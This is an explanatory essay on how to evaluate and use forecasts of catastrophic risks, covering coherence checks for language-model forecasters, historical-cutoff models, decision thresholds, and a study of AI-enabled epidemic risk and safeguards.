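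Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give an example in *Dutch Books for Language Models* about a share's next-day return. A model put the chance of a fall of up to one standard deviation at 40.00%, and the chance of a rise of up to one standard deviation at 38.33%. It put the chance of one or the other at 81.67%, although the two add up to only 78.33%. At these prices, an opponent who buys a third of a contract on each outcome and sells a third of a contract on the two combined makes about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the share does.

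The researchers tested 15 language models on 100 combinations of share and date, asking each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by accuracy gave a similar order to ranking them by coherence, with a correlation of 0.91. Some models may have learned the share prices in training, which would affect the accuracy ranking. Coherence depended heavily on the prompt. Irrelevant details could make a model's forecasts ten times less coherent, and adding a relevant news headline also made them less coherent.

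Some checks are much better guides to accuracy than others. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tried ten of them on a range of models from that period. The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with a worse Brier score for four of the checks, on questions from forecasting platforms and on questions written from news articles:

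| Rule tested | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The same question in different words gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) lies between the larger of P(A) and P(B) and their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |

The rule about conditional probabilities may do best because it is harder to satisfy by accident. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks but fails this one, because if A has a 50% chance and B has a 50% chance given A, both together should have a 25% chance. The three checks this forecaster fails also had the highest correlations on news questions, though the pattern was weaker on platform questions. The correlations come from a small set of models, and probably arise partly because better models are better at everything.

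Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. If we correct the 50% and 60% above to 45% and 55%, the total squared error over the two questions falls by 0.005 whether or not the event happens. But lowering the forecast for the event itself from 50% to 45% makes that forecast more accurate only if the event doesn't happen. When Paleka and colleagues used a similar method to correct a model's forecasts, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the correction but not reliably more accurate.

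Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasoning behind the forecasts as well as the numbers. They generated related questions for each ForecastBench question, had GPT-5.1 answer them all with web search, and trained a smaller model to reconcile the answers. On later questions, this reduced most inconsistencies by 80 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the written reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. An untrained model that reconciled the answers removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 improved the Brier score by 6.6%, so much of the gain was available without enforcing consistency. The trained model also learned from the outcomes of earlier questions, and no such outcomes exist for questions about extinction.

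Consistency checks are still useful for distant questions because they don't need outcomes. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 of them on questions that resolve by 2028. Their measure of inconsistency is also suited to small probabilities. It is about 0.0001 for a forecast of 50% for Yes and 51% for No, and about 50 times larger for 0.1% for Yes and 98.9% for No. Both pairs miss a total of 100% by one point, but in the second pair, 98.9% for No implies 1.1% for Yes, which is eleven times the stated probability.

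A coherent forecaster can still be completely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% has coherent beliefs. Extinction probabilities of 0.1% and 10% can each belong to a coherent set of forecasts. Checking for coherence can catch a forecaster who gives a higher risk of extinction by 2050 than by 2100, but it can't show which forecaster's probability is right.

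### Early signs of a distant event

Another approach is to find questions that resolve soon and bear on the distant one. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for generating them, called conditional trees, and tried it on AI risk in 2024, in a study listed on EA Forum's *Forecasting Research Institute* page. Forecasters estimate how likely the early sign is, and how likely the distant event is with and without it. The estimates have to satisfy

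P(event) = P(sign) × P(event if sign) + P(no sign) × P(event if no sign).

The AI sceptics who saw a 1% chance of evaluators finding self-copying models by 2030 would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if this happened. If it didn't, by the formula, their estimate should fall only to about 0.091%. They gave this second outcome a 99% chance, so they would almost certainly learn very little.

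If someone gives an early sign of a distant event probability *s*, seeing that sign can multiply their estimate of the event by at most 1/*s*. A sign that a sceptic considers as likely as not can therefore at most double their estimate, for example from 0.1% to 0.2%. A tenfold increase requires a sign the sceptic thinks has at most a 10% chance of appearing. The best indicators are ones that the two sides expect to turn out differently, because the result will then be evidence for one side's view.

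Resolving an indicator tests the forecast of that indicator but not its supposed link to the catastrophe, which remains a judgment. Two people may both correctly predict that AI will be able to copy itself and still disagree about whether that is dangerous. People can also change their minds about the link once they know how the indicator resolved, so organisers should record beforehand how likely forecasters think the catastrophe would be under each outcome.

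### Asking for very small probabilities

The wording of a question can greatly change people's forecasts of rare events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

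Neither answer is clearly what people truly believe. Percentages may lead people to think of numbers between 1 and 99, and very unlikely examples may pull their answers down. The survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't separate these effects. Asking some people for percentages with unlikely examples, and others for odds with everyday examples, would help separate them. One of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among superforecasters and experts because they are more used to probabilities or had already considered the question. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller could still change an estimate by a factor of 750.

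Other suggestions are to ask for the order of magnitude first (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say) and then for a number within it, or to show people what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives a 1% risk from all biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics could be shown that they attribute 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics. The scale also has to allow small answers. Metaculus doesn't allow forecasts below 0.1%, so nobody could enter the tournament's estimate of 0.0043% for extinction from causes such as asteroids. Researchers can check whether people use such small numbers sensibly by asking about risks with known frequencies, but this tests their grasp of small numbers rather than their knowledge of extinction.

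Even a careful calculation can understate a risk. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that an estimate of a tiny risk is suspect when the argument behind it is much more likely to be flawed than the event is to happen. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure. They apply this reasoning to safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. In practice, this means asking forecasters how likely their reasoning is to be wrong, and how large the risk would be if it were.

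### Models that know nothing after a past date

None of these methods tests accuracy over decades. Tetlock's 25-year study did, but only for people. According to Astral Codex Ten, the ideal experiment for AI would be to remove all knowledge of modern events from a model and then have it forecast. Researchers could use a model with no data from after 1930 to forecast events in 1931, 1950 and 2000, and score all the answers immediately.

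Telling a modern model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 Metaculus questions, with each model told to use only knowledge from before a given date. The models' forecasts of events before their training cutoffs still didn't behave like their forecasts of later events. To test forecasting on past events, researchers therefore have to train new models only on text written before those events.

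Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They then measured how surprising the wording of short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events was to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is an early hint of how foresight might fade, but the model made no forecasts. A sentence about a satellite may be surprising because the words are unfamiliar, and the list contains only events that happened. A proper test would also need questions about events that didn't happen, written as someone in 1930 might have asked them.

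The model's predictions are unimpressive. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it predicts that there will probably be no second world war and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. Yet Levine and colleagues report that it can also give some details of that war and of the division of Germany, so text from after 1930 must have got into its training data.

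*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes how later text can leak into the training data. The filter used one date per source, and for a journal that date could be the year it began, so volumes published decades later got through. As a result, the model had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Such leaks seem rare, since even by a lenient standard the tested models showed knowledge of fewer than 1% of later events. But the same models often failed on earlier events that they should have learned. Talkie gave a fully correct answer for 34.5% of those, and the 1913 model for 6.2% at best. This poor recall makes the low rate on later events weaker evidence that little later text got through.

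Leaks can also enter when developers teach a historical model to answer questions, because they often use modern AI to write or grade the examples. After this stage, an earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Luo and colleagues limited the problem by taking all the answers from old documents.

Forecast scores alone are a weak way to detect leaks. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) compared models with known cutoffs on forecasts of economic data. For a model with a 2011 cutoff, the difference in forecast error was 0.6%, but the 95% interval ran from −6.4% to +9.7%, so a leak large enough to matter could easily go undetected.

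The supply of old text is also limited. Luo and colleagues had 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and talkie had 260 billion. Much of this text comes from error-filled scans. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, training on ordinary scans was 30% as efficient as training on the same texts transcribed by people, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A later cutoff provides more and cleaner text but leaves fewer years to forecast. Other researchers have trained models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, but the largest has only 4 billion parameters, and none can be tested more than 26 years ahead.

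As a result, historical models are much weaker than the AI forecasters people want to test. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather enough text to train a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. In 2024, stronger models only matched the general public on ForecastBench. Even if a historical model can't predict anything 20 years ahead, a stronger model might.

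Weak models can also mislead researchers about how accuracy changes with time. *FOReCAst* (2025) found no clear decline in older models, such as GPT-2, as questions moved further from their training cutoffs. Distance may matter little, or these models may have forecast so poorly from the start that they had little accuracy to lose. Levine and colleagues plan to train larger models and measure how forecasting improves with size and declines with distance. If the trend is regular, researchers could extend it to stronger models, but that would itself be a long extrapolation.

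Even with better historical models, there would not be hundreds of independent catastrophes to test them on. Every model with a 1930 cutoff would be tested on the same Second World War and Cold War, so running more models or asking more questions about those events would add little evidence about skill at forecasting rare risks. Tests of these models would mainly measure accuracy on ordinary questions from past decades.

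Reciprocal scoring measures agreement and consistency checks measure coherence, but the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates of extinction from AI could both do perfectly well on each. Indicator questions and historical models measure accuracy on other events, so researchers who use them to choose between the two estimates must argue that the same skill applies to extinction. Better elicitation doesn't measure agreement, coherence or accuracy, but without it researchers may be comparing numbers that the forecasters don't really believe.

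## How forecasts inform decisions about catastrophic risk

Someone deciding whether to pay for a safeguard only needs to know whether the probability of the disaster is above the minimum that justifies the cost. Even a large disagreement between forecasters therefore affects the decision only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of that minimum.

### From a worry to an action

Suppose a health minister worries that AI could help someone start an epidemic. That worry is too vague for a forecast to be scored, so officials ask whether a human-caused epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Forecasters put the chance at 0.3%, and the minister can fund a programme that would halve it.

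Let *p* be the probability of the epidemic, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that the programme removes and *C* the programme's cost. The expected benefit is *p* × *r* × *L*, so the programme is worth funding if

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

If the loss would be $1 trillion, including the value placed on lives, the expected benefit is $1.5 billion at a probability of 0.3%. For a second forecaster, who says 0.03%, it is $150 million. Whether this tenfold disagreement matters depends on the cost:

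| Cost of the programme | Break-even probability | Decision at 0.3% | Decision at 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.02% | Fund | Fund |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | Fund | Don't fund |
| $10 billion | 2% | Don't fund | Don't fund |

Only the decision about the $1 billion programme depends on which forecaster is right. A minister who thinks the two are equally likely to be right would use their average, 0.165%, and turn the programme down. Finding out who is right before deciding would be worth up to $250 million, because there is an even chance that the programme is worth $500 million more than it costs. It would be worth nothing for the other two programmes, since the decision would stay the same. Similarly, the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differ about eightfold, but the difference matters only for measures whose break-even probability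 lies between the two estimates.

*Collaborative Intelligence*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, on the multi-trillion-dollar wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. He said that forecasting such decisions even one percentage point more accurately would be worth tens of billions of dollars. By the reasoning above, the extra accuracy is worth that much only if it has a good chance of changing the decision.

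The other numbers in the formula matter as much as the probability. If the programme removes 5% of the risk instead of 50%, every break-even probability in the table rises tenfold. Real estimates of the loss are also uncertain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts AI test results into expected deaths per year from epidemics started by lone attackers, and compares its estimates with those of reviewers, including six subject experts and five superforecasters. It also calls for better evidence to support the assumptions.

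Decision-makers can commit in advance to act when a forecast reaches a set threshold, which makes a warning harder to ignore later. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests that funders promise money, for example $100 million, to be released when a trusted forecast of an AI-enabled disaster reaches 5%, 50% or 75%, so that the money could arrive before the disaster. These triggers would be far too high for the minister, whose $1 billion programme is already worthwhile at 0.2%. The essay also warns that organisers can use forecasts as propaganda by asking leading questions or picking sympathetic forecasters. A fixed trigger would increase the temptation to do this, because pushing the forecast past it would release the money.

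### Conditional and causal forecasts

The minister also needs a forecast of what the programme would do. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. A causal forecast estimates how much one event would change the probability of the other. The two can differ widely. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, voters may reject a government because the economy is already weak, and it may stay weak whoever wins, so a weak economy can be more likely if the government loses even though the loss doesn't cause it.

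Here is an invented case in which the winner has no effect on the economy at all:

| Economy before the election | Chance of this | Chance that the opposition wins | Chance of a recession afterwards, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Strong | 60% | 40% | 10% |

The correct conditional forecasts are a 32% chance of recession if the opposition wins and 20% if the government wins. The difference of 12 percentage points arises because 54% of opposition victories come in a weak economy, compared with 25% of government victories. Someone who read the difference as the effect of who wins would wrongly blame the opposition for the extra risk.

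Forecasting the weak and strong cases separately removes the error, because within each case the chance of recession is the same whoever wins. Real elections involve many more circumstances, and ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations. That is too many to ask people to forecast, but an AI could forecast them all at moderate cost. At least one company already tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The method fails if forecasters leave out a circumstance that affects both the election and the economy.

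A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. *Forecasting the way I think about it* points out that a forecast of a policy's effect with all else equal can't be scored, because the policy is never the only thing that changes.

AI forecasters' results on ordinary questions don't necessarily carry over to conditional ones. About a year before the Astral Codex Ten article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. When interviewed for the article, the institute's researchers expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. They were preparing a new benchmark to measure the gap.

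The institute plans to test causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see how often each outcome follows with and without the change. They can then score an AI's causal forecasts against those frequencies. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but the researchers hope that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts is similar in both. That is uncertain, because a game has fixed rules and records every relevant fact, while the main difficulty in the election example is knowing which facts matter.

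### The study of AI and human-caused epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute applied conditional forecasts to a real policy question in its 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh.

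Participants first gave a baseline estimate. They then revised it for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, on the assumption that tests in early 2026 would show them. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. In others, AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and participants estimated the risk with and without safeguards. These are the median expert's main answers:

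| Scenario | Risk of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their leading models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, prompts that get around their restrictions. The other was a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together they removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the AI capability had added, or nearly 90%. The drop to 0.4% started from 1.25%, the figure for the influenza scenario, not from the 1.5% that appears shortly before the 0.4% in the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

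If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $1 trillion, reducing its probability by 0.85 percentage points is worth $8.5 billion. If every probability estimate is ten times too high, the reduction is still worth $850 million. A government that expected the influenza scenario and could introduce both safeguards for less than $850 million wouldn't need to settle the disagreement first.

The median respondent expected AI to match the best virology team only after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey ended, the institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. On those questions, o3 outscored 94% of the individual virologists. The institute thinks AI had probably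 also reached another of the 13 capabilities, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

The experts' 1.5% was a conditional forecast, so it is not necessarily their risk estimate now that the condition has been met. An expert might have raised the conditional forecast for reasons beyond the test itself. A fivefold rise implies that the expert gave the result at most a 20% chance. Such an early result would suggest that AI was advancing faster in general, so other dangerous capabilities might also arrive sooner.

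A later survey gives some evidence that passing the threshold did not have the predicted effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely it was that an outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The survey took place after August 2025, when AI had already passed the virology threshold, yet the median forecast was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants, so comparing them does not directly test whether anyone changed their mind.

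The same 77 people also forecast a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Unlike a conditional forecast, a randomised trial measures a causal effect directly. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The table shows how many participants completed all three core tasks and what each group of forecasters had expected:

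| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

If the groups were about equal in size, there were five successes without AI and four with it. A simple 95% interval for AI's effect runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points. This rules out the 15-point gain that the median forecasts implied, but AI could still have nearly doubled the success rate. We also can't tell from the trial what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory, so a benchmark threshold alone may be a poor trigger for action.

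Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is the break-even probability for the minister's $1 billion programme. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the participants' median estimate would rise to 0.7%.

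### Who asks and who receives the answer

The UK government's Cosmic Bazaar is a forecasting tournament for officials. Its questions have included whether China will invade Taiwan by a given date and how far Arctic sea ice will shrink. In its first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts using only public information, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment runs the tournament from within the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council.

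The forecasts thus have a short route to decision-makers. The Economist's article describes one case in which they had some effect. Answers to a question about Mozambique in October 2020 suggested a higher risk of jihadist activity than officials had assumed, and others in government then looked more closely. The higher estimate later proved right, but there is no documented change in policy. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* notes that the tournament's results aren't public, so outsiders can't judge how typical the case was.

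American intelligence agencies started earlier but found it harder to keep such programmes going. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled its Policy Analysis Market before trading began, after an outcry over betting on national security. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that the Good Judgment Project beat the intelligence agencies' own classified prediction market by 25–30%. Despite this accuracy, the project did not become part of routine analysis. Ciocca and colleagues explain that some programmes advanced the science of forecasting without a clear user in mind, and that policymakers can see the benefits of a new weapon more easily than those of better forecasts.

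The RAND Forecasting Initiative took requests from RAND researchers and the policymakers they support, then broke each broad concern into questions that could be resolved, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under its earlier name, INFER, the programme listed its intended uses as early warning, risk assessment and resource allocation. In 2023, INFER and Cosmic Bazaar asked their separate crowds of forecasters the same questions about AI, biofuels and the future of the internet to compare the answers.

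The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has now closed, reports that it had 3,433 forecasters and published 409 questions over seven seasons. It says the forecasts informed RAND's research and policy analysis. Its permanent archive contains accuracy rankings and 298 scored questions, but no record of what policymakers did with the forecasts.

Before it closed, the initiative worked with Metaculus on a method for connecting forecasts to planning. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* uses this method to examine how the AI landscape will change now that AI agents run as desktop products. Analysts break the problem into scenarios and forecasting questions, brief policymakers on the trends, and revise the scenarios when a question resolves unexpectedly. The briefings should coincide with planning cycles so that policymakers get the forecasts before they decide. The summary gives no example of a decision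 that changed as a result.

The Forecasting Research Institute publishes its panels' answers for anyone to use. Its account of the biological-risk study doesn't mention any government or company that acted on the findings. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* describes the theory behind much public forecasting as "supply-side", meaning that if forecasters produce accurate forecasts, policymakers will use them. That theory doesn't address who has the authority, money and time to respond.

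Governments have also bought forecasts directly. In early 2024 the UK's technology department paid the research organisation Rethink Priorities for work on "assessing and forecasting AI developments, outcomes and risks". Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement site, lists the revised value as £66,201 for less than three months' work. The Straits Times reports that Mantic, an AI forecasting company, has worked for the British government, but doesn't say what the government asked. It also reports that Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. The clearest reported use is in finance, where Mantic's co-founder says customers consult its forecasts when making trading decisions.

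Forecasts may influence decisions despite the thin record, because officials may use them in secret or combine them with so much other advice that nobody can tell what changed the decision. But *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* also says leaders might ignore forecasts because a public accuracy record can embarrass powerful people, and because a forecaster's average past performance means little to someone making a single high-stakes choice. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that intelligence agencies review how forecasts affected decisions and their outcomes. Such a review would be more convincing if, before seeing the forecast, officials wrote down what they intended to do.

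### False precision

A figure such as 0.3% can make forecasters seem to know more than they do, but people interpret words for probability very differently. Mellers and colleagues cite research in which the middle half of people's interpretations of "possible" spanned up to 43 percentage points. In 2015 the US National Intelligence Council recommended a scale of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certainly". On that scale, 0.3% and 0.03% would both be "remote", yet they lead to opposite decisions about the $1 billion programme.

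The evidence that small differences between probabilities are informative comes from superforecasters' answers to ordinary short-range questions, so it can't justify the decimal places in an estimate of epidemic risk. Showing how much forecasters disagree answers the objection better. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the initial estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. At 0.005%, even the $100 million programme isn't worth funding. A minister who saw only the median would not know that at least a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at or below that level.

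### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning that helps prevent a catastrophe can look wrong afterwards. If a government responds to a forecast of an epidemic and no epidemic follows, critics can say the danger was never real. A promised response can also make an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose the risk is 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them, and a government has promised to introduce them if the forecast reaches 1%. No published forecast can then match the actual risk, because a forecast of 1% or more triggers the safeguards and lowers the risk to 0.4%, while anything lower leaves the risk at 1.25%.

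Two conditional forecasts, one with the safeguards and one without, avoid this trap. Both can be correct whatever the government does, and comparing them shows the benefit of acting. Afterwards, only the forecast for the course the government chose can be scored, and one outcome is weak evidence of how accurate a forecast of a rare event was. Past records don't solve this problem, because governments may act mainly when danger is high. Disasters may then be more common after action than after inaction, for the same reason that recessions were more common after opposition victories.

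### Questions chosen because they can be resolved

The American tournaments of the 2010s needed hundreds of questions with quick, clear answers. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this made the questions less relevant to policy. Decision-makers tend to ask what Russia wants or whether they should adopt a policy, and a contest can't easily score either answer. *Telling the Future* adds that the probability of one outcome is hard to act on by itself, because people also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it less likely.

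Involving decision-makers in writing the questions should help. Forecasters can also split a vague question into smaller ones. To judge whether China is becoming more aggressive, they might estimate how likely it would be to seize a particular island by a certain date if it were becoming more aggressive, and how likely if it were not. As with other early signs, scoring the forecast about the island doesn't test how strongly a seizure would indicate growing aggression. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes fitting forecasting more closely to the structured methods that analysts already use, which would at least present the probability alongside the reasoning. AI forecasters may also help because they can answer a decision-maker's follow-up questions in minutes.

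### Many users of similar models

Cheap AI forecasts could lead many institutions to make the same mistake at once. Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, discusses this danger of correlated failures in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*. If three agencies each have a 5% chance of missing a threat, all three will miss it once in 8,000 cases when their errors are independent, but could miss it as often as once in 20 when they all rely on the same model.

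Human forecasters share blind spots too, as the superforecasters' low forecasts of AI progress show, so avoiding AI wouldn't remove the problem. An agency can reduce it by having people, or a model from another developer, record a forecast before they see the main system's answer. Analysts can then look more closely at the questions where the two forecasts disagree. Buying from several forecasting companies may add less variety than it seems to, because many of them build on the same few language models and search the same news. An agency that uses a somewhat weaker model as a check loses a little accuracy on ordinary questions but has a better chance of catching an error that all the other forecasts share.
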